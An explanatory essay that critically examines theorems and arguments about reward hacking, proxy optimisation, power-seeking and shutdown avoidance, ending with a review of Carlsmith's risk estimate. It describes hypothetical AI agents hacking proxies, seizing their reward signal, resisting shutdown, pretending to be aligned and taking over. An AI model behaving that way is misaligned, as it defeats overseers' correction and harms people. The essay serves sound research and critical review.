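That existence proof needed a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. A proxy can then rank the two correctly, reverse their order or rank them equally, and none of these gives the kind of proxy the theorem was supposed to guarantee.

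A claim of unhackability therefore means little until the writer says which policies it covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable over a set of two policies, the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy. This guarantees that the first policy cannot beat the reference on the repaired reward while doing worse on the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover any other policy that training might produce.

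The main theorem also proves nothing about harm. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that we cannot tell from a proxy's hackability whether the policy it leads to is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The theorem supports the claim that an imperfect learned reward comes with no general guarantee, but a writer who claims that optimising it will end badly needs another argument.

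### How far an agent pushes the proxy

Developers rarely optimise a learned reward to its limit. They stop training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting version. Several results from 2025 and 2026 are about how much optimisation is too much.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how true reward changes as an agent optimises a proxy more strongly. Its theorem states that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, at a "hacking threshold". The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for cases where true reward keeps rising however strongly the agent optimises the proxy.

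The paper describes boundedness as its only assumption about the true reward, but boundedness alone cannot guarantee a single threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve that shifts steadily upwards as optimisation gets stronger, and the true reward rises and falls with the score like a sine wave. The average true reward then also follows a sine wave, so it changes direction many times. Anyone who cites the single threshold should add the assumption that the true reward itself does not keep changing direction as the score increases.

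According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on how measures fail once they become targets, the effect of optimising a proxy beyond the threshold depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the true goal. As very large errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Two proxies that are equally accurate on ordinary cases can therefore produce very different results when heavily optimised.

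A small error can also be enough, at least in an environment built to show it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one with a final goal worth M points, an intermediate goal that is useful only for reaching it, and a common state where the agent spends a very long time after each success. The proxy is correct except that it gives M/20 points at the intermediate goal. If M is 100 and each success takes about 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal yields roughly 0.1 points a step and staying at the intermediate goal yields 5, so an agent that maximises the proxy never finishes the task. The theorem covers only this example and does not establish how often real reward functions have this problem.

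The most ambitious of these papers connects the danger to the amount of information in the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, not actions. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for average performance to stay above a safety threshold. Their lower bound is:

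bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome makes this average highest. D is how far the safety threshold lies above a baseline, roughly the true reward an agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary goal.

The size of the bound depends entirely on these inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, the baseline is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers would need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes. For D to reach even one terabyte, the baseline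 would have to shrink from 0.001 to about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The theorem converts an assumed rarity of good outcomes into a number of bits, but it does not show that good outcomes are that rare.

The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about the others. A second theorem relaxes this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Human preferences have more structure than either version allows. "Catastrophic" here means performing below a threshold that can be as high as the performance of the best policy chosen without any information. This need not be a disaster in the ordinary sense, although the paper's example, an agent that loosens an electricity grid's safety limits to reduce recorded outages, could cause a serious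 one.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can supply, there is some proxy that, when optimised to some limited degree, does better than the best uninformed policy. The result requires that policies that look equally good in advance are not always equally good in reality. The proof does not show how a developer could find the right proxy or know when to stop optimising.

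*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", a planning distance within which an agent's errors stay below a chosen size. At a discount rate of 0.9, the permitted error in a policy's total score grows as 100 times the error in the agent's predictions, and at 0.99 as 10,000 times. The result assumes that the agent has the correct reward function but makes errors about how the world works. The paper gives no safe horizon for an agent whose reward function is wrong, though its result is easy to mistake for a limit on proxy optimisation.

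### Reward as a sign of success or as the signal itself

In the results so far, the agent has a definite proxy to maximise. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne's 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, concerns an agent that has to work out from experience what its rewards depend on. The example that the University of Oxford gives is an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen:

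- Reward comes from people smiling, so it is a sign of success.
- Reward comes from the camera registering a smile, so the signal itself is what counts.

The explanations make the same predictions until the camera sees a picture of a smile instead of a real one. The agent could test them by gluing a photograph of a smiling person over its camera. If the reward still arrives, the second explanation is correct, and the agent can collect more reward by protecting the photograph than by pleasing anyone. The agent has understood its situation correctly, because the device does reward images. Choosing a better thing to reward would not remove the ambiguity, since every reward has to reach the agent through some physical device.

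The argument depends on the same six assumptions as Cohen's essay, and each serves a different purpose. Cohen has suggested most of the exceptions in the last column.

| Assumption | What the argument uses it for | An agent that might be an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | It thinks of both explanations | One that never considers where its reward comes from |
| 2. Rational learning | It sees that settling the question is worthwhile | One designed to be pessimistic, or to stay close to imitating people |
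| 3. No strong bias against the signal explanation | It takes that explanation seriously | One that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. A cheap test | It carries out the test | One that cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| 5. What theory does not rule out is probably achievable | Some way to secure the signal exists | One sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
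| 6. Probable victory over weaker agents | People cannot take the signal back | One too weak to outwit people |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a robot and prove what it must do, so no robot that fits the definition can be a counterexample. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is not a theorem about built systems, because it depends on six assumptions and an engineer could make one of them false for a particular machine by building it differently.

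What the result proves also depends on the phrase "sufficiently advanced", which Cohen has explained means capable of taking over the world if the agent wanted to. This makes the sixth assumption almost true by definition, but leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent. Cohen and Hutter's popular article, republished by the technology news site The Decoder, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". A reader who doesn't know the definition, including a legislator who heard Cohen and Osborne's evidence to the UK Parliament, could easily think this refers to the next generation of products.

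One critic accepted that an advanced agent might interfere with its rewards but could not see why the six assumptions alone meant that everyone would die. According to the University of Oxford, Cohen argues that the agent can always use more energy to make its sensors a little more secure, so it will compete with people for the energy they need to grow food. This argument assumes that the agent maximises expected reward far into the future and has no competing goal. An agent that was satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its reward would have a reason to stop taking more energy.

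Critics also dispute whether training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward at all. One compared the agent to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than meditation but refuses them because taking them would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without deliberately seeking reward. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to work out from its scores what raises them and then do more of that, so it behaves as a reward-seeker would, whatever its deeper motives.

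Cohen's reply is convincing for agents that must learn a new task from its rewards. It is weaker for an agent that learned its goals in training and no longer needs rewards to determine what to do. For that kind of agent, experiments on reward-seeking in trained models are better evidence than Cohen's argument.

### Scope conditions by paper

| Scope condition | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Skalse and colleagues | Marklund and colleagues | Cohen, Hutter and Osborne |
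|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of result | Theorem | Theorem | Theorem | Argument from six assumptions |
| Fault in the goal | The proxy omits at least one valued attribute | The proxy ranks some policies differently from the true reward | The proxy contains too little information about the true reward | The rewards do not reveal whether the outcome or the signal counts |
| Degree of optimisation | The robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go | None specified; the theorem compares pairs of policies | The agent maximises the proxy and knows its environment | The agent plans far ahead and learns rationally |
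| Environment | Shared resources; extreme states are impossible or bad; an omitted attribute can fall far enough | Finite states and actions; the agent can follow any stochastic policy | Rewards of different outcomes, or groups of outcomes, are independent | Unfamiliar, with a cheap test and many possible actions |
| Correction by people | None in the main theorem; regular correction is one of the remedies | Not in the model | None; the objective is fixed | People try to intervene and lose |
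| Conclusion | True value eventually falls to any chosen level, given enough room to fall | Some improvement on the proxy would be a loss in truth | Average performance falls below the safety threshold unless the proxy contains enough information | The agent seizes its reward signal and everyone dies |

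## Testing the step from a theorem to a claim about future AI systems

Thorstad uses the example of a bank he would not rob to distinguish three possible meanings of "Advanced AI systems will seek power." He argues that a case for permanent human disempowerment needs the strongest of the three.

| Claim | Content | What the power-seeking theorems contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of goals | Direct support, if "power" means having more options |
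| Goal pursuit | Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things | Support inside the model, where agents act optimally; outside it, only with an assumption about which goals agents have |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity | None; the models contain no people to disempower |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem comes closest to showing catastrophic goal pursuit, because its agent strips a region of its resources, but the theorem assumes that the agent cares little or nothing about that region. Thorstad notes that several later authors define instrumental convergence as goal realisation alone. A document that cites those authors for "instrumental convergence" may therefore have support only for the claim that power is useful.

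In the models, an optimal agent does whatever best serves its one goal, so no further argument is needed to show that it will pursue what is useful. Real agents also weigh the drawbacks. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failing. Some people have answered that acquiring power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about the agent's desires.

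Writers usually argue from pursuit to catastrophe by claiming that the systems will be misaligned. Thorstad objects that catastrophe depends on how badly misaligned they are. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that enough of it would outweigh disempowerment. He doubts that training will produce either. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise the moral objection, but only weak evidence about what a far more capable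 agent would do.

### Whether shutdown avoidance is the premise the argument needs

Thorstad calls his first challenge to the 2021 theorem "premise shifting". As he reconstructs it, the shutdown result would support the premise that an agent already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity is likely to resist being switched off. That premise is useful against anyone who thinks we could simply switch such an agent off, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to have such goals.

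The missing step is Turner and colleagues' conjecture about taking resources, and Thorstad considers two ways to defend it. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, partly so that people can't use them to remove those options. He answers, drawing on Gallow, that an agent might lose options by disempowering people, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. An agent could also value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second defence is that the theorem is already about power, but an agent can seek power in the theorem's sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

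Defenders can reply that the theorem covers more than the premise Thorstad assigns to it. It counts reward functions of every kind, including harmless ones. If the result carried over to real systems, a system with an ordinary goal would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, and it could come into conflict with people without having a catastrophic goal. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

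Whether they would see it that way depends on when one agent's power comes at another's expense. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. This is the case when people want to switch off a system that needs to keep running. Tarsney leaves the formal treatment of this question to future work. Blocking one attempt at shutdown would still require much less than disempowering everyone.

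The challenge therefore succeeds against a document that cites the theorem as proof that AI systems will try to take over, but is much weaker against one that cites it when discussing whether people could correct a system that had gone wrong.

### Replacing shutdown with Dreamland

A risk argument also needs a threat that nobody can easily remove, and Thorstad doubts that the 2021 paper has identified one. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, so by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions favour entering it.

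In the robot vacuum cleaner example, adding outcomes inside the cupboard can reverse the majority. With one cupboard and three rooms, continuing had a three-to-one majority. If the robot can instead settle in any of nine different dreams in the cupboard, there are twelve final outcomes, and the best one is a dream in three quarters of the ways to assign the rewards. Dreaming now has the three-to-one majority, although a dreaming robot is no more useful or dangerous to anyone than one that is switched off.

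Thorstad presents defenders of the original shutdown argument with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy fix. If they say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the dreams are much the same and value them similarly, they have given up counting states, which the original argument relied on.

A defender can question how easy the fix is. Developers want a system that works until someone stops it, and a robot that heads for Dreamland at the first opportunity does no cleaning. They would have to train the robot to stay out of Dreamland until told otherwise, and that training would remove many of the goals that made Dreamland attractive.

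Counting only the differences that matter to an agent's goals is also a good reply to the second half of the dilemma. If the robot's goals concern the flat, nine ways of counting sheep leave the flat in the same condition and earn the same reward, so the count goes back to one outcome against three. Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem allows for this, because the settings it shuffles need not be the rewards of individual states.

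This reply, however, requires evidence about which outcomes the system's goals distinguish, and the theorem provides none. The goals may not distinguish between the rooms any more than between the dreams. If a robot cares only whether it is running or switched off, there are just two outcomes to count, and those in which it keeps running are no longer the majority. Anyone who relies on a count should be able to explain why the outcomes are divided that way.

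### Goals the agent could easily have had

Thorstad's remaining challenge, "motivational inertness", is the most serious, because it applies even if everyone agrees on how to count. An agent acts on its own values, and relabelled versions of those values have no effect on it. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts down. If we swap the 3 with the value of a spot in the right-hand room, we get a different agent, which goes to that spot instead.

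The relabelling matters only if the swapped values could easily have come about, for instance through slightly different training. Thorstad tests this on himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would think robbery mildly good and helping terrible, and Thorstad does not believe he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Suppose we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Now 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values favour a crime, the same count that favoured continuing over the cupboard, but he is no more likely to commit one than before.

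Later theorems partly address this problem. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper relies on retargetability, a property of the procedure that produces behaviour, such as a training method. If a method is retargetable, it would produce agents with the relabelled goals when given different inputs, so those goals are real alternatives. The 2022 theorem also does not assume optimality, so the objection that trained systems are not optimal no longer applies. But the theorem does not establish which inputs designers will choose, and designers do not choose rewards at random.

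Krakovna and Kramar deal more directly with the example of the old lady. During their upbringing, people often meet with disapproval when they take other people's things, so a goal that favours robbery is not compatible with that training. Their theorem would not count such a goal, because it shuffles only the values of untested situations.

The remaining dispute is over how a system comes to value those untested situations. Someone who has never had the chance to blackmail anybody forms an opinion of blackmail by extending what they have learned about theft and cruelty, so the opinion is not arbitrary. If trained systems generalise in a similarly orderly way, the assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is false. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) covers over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar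 environments, and reports that salient features have a driving role in generalisation. Orderly generalisation need not be safe, since the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had also extended a pattern from its training.

The other two challenges still apply to Krakovna and Kramar's result. Its conclusion is still about avoiding shutdown. Dreamland would also reverse its count, because the agent could return to a favourite dream repeatedly, whereas in their model it collects the shutdown reward only once.

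Thorstad also needs to defend his own assumption that a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning and training data would still conclude that removing itself was better than disempowering humanity. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, gives a reason to doubt this, because a system may understand what people would think of its actions without caring.

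Turner has since become much more critical of how the 2021 theorem treats reward. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post explaining the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, and he points readers to the 2022 paper as more realistic. The post also describes an earlier version of the theorems, which assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution.

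### What we can predict without knowing the goals

If nobody knows what goals training will give an agent, we can treat those goals as random and see what we can still predict. Gallow does this for an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He assumes the goals are random for the sake of argument, although he thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

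Each way the world could turn out satisfies Sia's desires to some degree. Gallow assumes that these degrees are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. From this, Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them would bring it money, technology or survival.

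He does find three biases when there are more options or several stages. The first is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected value near the average, because good results offset bad ones. An act with one certain result is more often very good or very bad, and so more often the best available. In his illustration with three acts, the probabilities that Sia chooses each one are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias does not favour self-improvement, since Sia can't easily predict what it would choose after becoming cleverer.

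Sia is also more likely to preserve its desires in many simple cases. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it is certain to take the first prize. Keeping its desires leaves two possible results, while changing them leaves one. If the three results are equally likely to be the best, Sia has a two in three chance of keeping its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

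The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to further choices, which seems similar to what the power-seeking theorems describe. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it passes up the first one nine times in ten. But Gallow shows that the same bias can lead Sia to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it lives. With up to nine rounds, there are ten possible plans, and only one of them takes the safe option at the start. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it has a nine-in-ten chance of playing at least one round.

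All three biases make some acts more likely than others without making any of them likely. Gallow gives the example of people asked to pick a number between one and a billion, who are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but unlikely to say either. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that it gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

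Less reassuringly, he also proves that Sia chooses any given act from a menu of n with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). If one of three acts would kill everyone, Sia chooses it with a probability of at least 25 per cent. With twenty acts, the guaranteed minimum falls to about one in 500,000. These figures assume that desires are random, so, like the 2021 count, they are not forecasts for trained systems.

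Tarsney defends more of the convergence claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another offers and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. With some idealisation, this argument applies to survival, because a surviving agent could always do nothing. It also applies to money, energy and computing power, to the extent that they are useful whatever the agent's goal.

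Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions largely because they disagree about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, while Gallow lets Sia care about the act as well. A machine that values calculating pi may therefore not want to stop to destroy humanity, even if it would have more computers afterwards. Under Gallow's assumption, no act offers exactly what another offers plus something extra.

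Even for agents that care only about outcomes, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two positions, here with four possible outcomes:

- In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

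Whether A or B is more attractive depends on how many of the four outcomes the agent would accept. An agent that would accept any of three is certain to get one of them in A, but has only a five in six chance in B. An agent that wants exactly one outcome has a one in three chance of getting it in A and a one in two chance in B. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the convergence results may often give no prediction.

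The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every possible goal, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. His results are therefore most predictive for an agent with superhuman abilities, unless it already expects a very good outcome or would have to give up a great deal to gain power. They may tell us little about agents in a world like today's, where even the strongest cannot hope to control everything. A writer who uses this exception needs separate evidence that some system will get that close to absolute power, because Tarsney's result does not show that one will.

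Tarsney describes Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments as mainly negative, since they identify a lack of support for the convergence claim without trying to refute it. Thorstad concludes that governments' level of concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. A reader who accepts all their criticisms should remove whatever probability the theorems had added to an estimate, but the criticisms alone are no reason to lower it further.

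### Measuring what training favours

Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want. One approach is to measure which traits become more common under reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team has tested it on real training runs.

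*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how traits spread through a population. The central idea is that a trait becomes more common when it goes together with reward. In a simplified version, suppose that 10 per cent of an agent's attempts at a task show some trait, that these attempts earn 1.2 points on average, and that the rest earn 1 point. If training strengthens attempts in proportion to their reward, then:

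change in the trait's share = p(1 − p) × (difference in reward) / (average reward) = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 1.02 ≈ 0.018

The trait's share rises from 10 to about 11.8 per cent after one round and to about 81 per cent after 20. If attempts with the trait earned 0.8 points instead, it would almost vanish after 20 rounds. The calculation uses only the trait's starting share and its relationship with reward, not the number of possible goals.

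Training can make a trait more or less common even if nobody rewards the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes an experiment in which reward depended on the hidden quality of an action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation tracked the changes closely. Shutdown avoidance could spread in this way if it tended to accompany persistence and persistence earned reward. It could also die out if developers often interrupted the agent and penalised resistance, and counting reward functions cannot distinguish these two cases.

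A count could still matter if it helped estimate a trait's starting share, but a trait that starts rare may not stay rare. *Physics of RL* studies reasoning aimed at reward itself in a toy model. In that model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, but with enough variety it always does. Evidence from real systems is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a reward-seeking effect, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3.

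This approach answers Thorstad's complaint about inertness better than the theorems do, because it concerns the agent that training produces. Researchers can measure how a trait spreads during training, but to make a forecast about a situation that training never included, they still have to assume how the trait carries over.

### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Mathematical results show that advanced AI systems are likely to seek power". The 2021 theorem supports something much narrower, a count of goals in a simple model. A reviewer can find what the writer has added by asking:

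1. Does the forecast need power to be useful, agents to pursue it, or agents to pursue it to a catastrophic degree? Which of these does the cited result support?
2. Is the result about avoiding shutdown, while the forecast is about taking resources or control from people? If so, what connects them?
3. Would the majority survive if someone divided the outcomes differently, for example by replacing shutdown with Dreamland?
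4. What turns the count of goals into a probability, and does the writer defend that assumption?
5. Could the training in question produce the goals that the theorem counts, and is there evidence about which of them it favours?
6. Has "more likely than the alternative" become "likely"?
7. What would the system have to risk or give up to gain power, and how good would its chances be?

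## Finding where a theorem enters a probability estimate

To judge how much a probability estimate depends on a theorem, a reader first has to find where the document cites it. Searching for the authors' names finds most citations, and searching for "formal", "theorem" and "prove" usually finds the rest. For each citation, the reader should note whether it is in the main text or a footnote, which premise it supports, how the writer introduces it and which scope conditions the writer states. The reader should then delete the citation and see what support the premise still has.

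*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives each premise its own probability and a short explanation, so it is a good place to try finding where a theorem enters an estimate.

### Six premises and their product

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They make and carry out plans. They understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

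| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
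| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5 per cent and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He warns that the numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

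In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about. The six numbers in the table still multiply to about 5 per cent, so it would be a mistake to cite the higher figure as their product.

### Three footnotes

Carlsmith cites work that formalises power-seeking or the failure of proxies in three places, all of them footnotes.

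| Footnote | Claim in the main text | How he introduces the citation | Premise it serves | Scope conditions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Suitably intelligent planning agents will by default have incentives to gain power | Turner and colleagues, for "a more formal definition" of power | Background to 3 and 4 | None |
| 68 | Power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition" | Turner and colleagues, for "a formal version of a similar argument" | 3 | None |
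| 89 | Optimising a proxy can break its connection with the intended outcome | David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, for "an abstract categorization" | 3 | None |

The bibliography lists only one work by Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, under 2021. Footnotes 15 and 68 seem to cite two, because one gives the year as 2020 and the other as 2019. A reader who simply counted citations would count this work as two supporting papers.

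Neither footnote mentions that the theorem is about optimal agents in a finite model, or that "most" refers to a count of reward functions without weighting them by likelihood. However, the phrase "a similar argument" is modest and fair. Carlsmith starts with an agent that already has a problematic goal and can see that power would help, whereas the theorem counts possible goals.

Footnote 15 is more likely to mislead. The definition of power recommended there comes from a model with only one agent, but the passage it supports ends with AI systems permanently disempowering people. In that passage, one side gains power at the other's expense.

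The theorem's central idea appears in the main text without a citation. Carlsmith writes that an agent with more options is more likely, other things being equal, to have a good one, and he suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

He also doesn't use other formal work that was available to him. He doesn't assume that his agents maximise expected utility, so he doesn't rely on the theorem behind Omohundro's argument about rational economic agents. When he discusses competition between AI developers, he warns that game-theoretical models are very different from political reality. His bibliography doesn't include Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorem is about taking resources. He supports that point instead with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock away ramps the seekers could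 have used, although nobody had rewarded them for touching the ramps. He adds that OpenAI was not trying to discourage this behaviour and that it is unclear how much the agents were planning.

### What is left when the citations are removed

Deleting the three footnotes would not weaken premises 1, 2 or 6, which Carlsmith supports with forecasts of AI progress, the usefulness of systems that can plan, and a judgement about what humanity would lose.

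Premise 5 also keeps all its support. Carlsmith considers how a system might obtain money, computing power, human helpers or weapons, and what obstacles it would meet. He thinks people might well contain the problem even after a trillion dollars of damage, so he puts the premise at only 40 per cent.

His reasons for premise 4 are mostly about people, and none depends on a theorem. He expects some developers to be careless and countries to coordinate badly, as they have on climate change. But he also expects smaller failures to give some warning, and he thinks companies and governments would have strong incentives to avoid such damaging mistakes.

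The footnotes mainly support premise 3, but that premise also keeps nearly all its support without them. To explain the 40 per cent, Carlsmith mentions the difficulty of choosing a good proxy, training methods that select for good behaviour without directly controlling a system's goals, and the possibility that a system would pretend to be aligned. He also gives reasons for doubt, such as that training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and that ordinary testing might reveal many of the remaining problems before deployment.

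Carlsmith bases premise 3 on a hypothesis he calls Instrumental Convergence, which says that if an APS system plans in pursuit of a problematic goal, we should by default expect it to seek power in some situations. He does not give the hypothesis its own probability, so we cannot calculate how much it contributes to the 5 per cent estimate. He defends it by pointing out how useful power is and by comparing AI systems with people. For example, most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company.

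He calls the hypothesis an empirical claim and describes how it could fail. For example, an AI system running an electricity grid might have the faulty goal of supplying only one of two towns, but would never consider any plan that involved gaining power. Training might produce many systems like this. He lists this part of the argument among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

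The estimate therefore depends heavily on the informal idea and hardly at all on the theorem. Thorstad's objections to the step from "power is useful" to "agents will pursue it" thus threaten the 5 per cent estimate more than his objections to the theorem do.

Carlsmith published a shorter version of the argument in 2025 as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. As Thorstad reproduces it, the chapter has the same six premises, each still conditional on the earlier ones, and defines misaligned behaviour in the same words. The two texts are so similar that a document could easily cite the chapter for something that is only in a footnote to the report. A reviewer should check the version that the document cites.

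### Related arguments by other authors

The philosopher Leonard Dung presented a related argument in 2024. According to Thorstad, Dung is among those who define instrumental convergence only as the usefulness of certain goals. A power-seeking theorem would therefore support instrumental convergence in that sense better than it would support the premise that AI systems will actually seek power over people. Thorstad counts Dung's case, like Carlsmith's, as an informal argument from misalignment, so it would keep most of its support if we removed any theorem from it.

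Thorstad also suggests that researchers began proving power-seeking theorems because informal arguments like these had failed to persuade people. But Carlsmith's estimate still relies mostly on the informal arguments, and one of the best-known surveys of AI risk relies on them entirely.

That survey is Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which they wrote for a wide audience. Its section on power-seeking draws heavily on Carlsmith and reduces his argument to three premises:

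1. There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. It is probably harder to build perfectly controlled agents than imperfectly controlled ones that still look attractive to deploy.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these premises "plausible but not certain" and give them no probabilities. They cite no power-seeking theorem. Their support for the third premise includes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment and the political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory that a state that wants only to survive may still need power if others might attack it and it can't rely on anyone to defend it. They illustrate the failure of proxies with examples such as the 1902 rat bounty in Hanoi, where residents cut off rats' tails to collect the reward and let the rats go. Neither the premises nor this support for them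 depends on formal results about AI agents.

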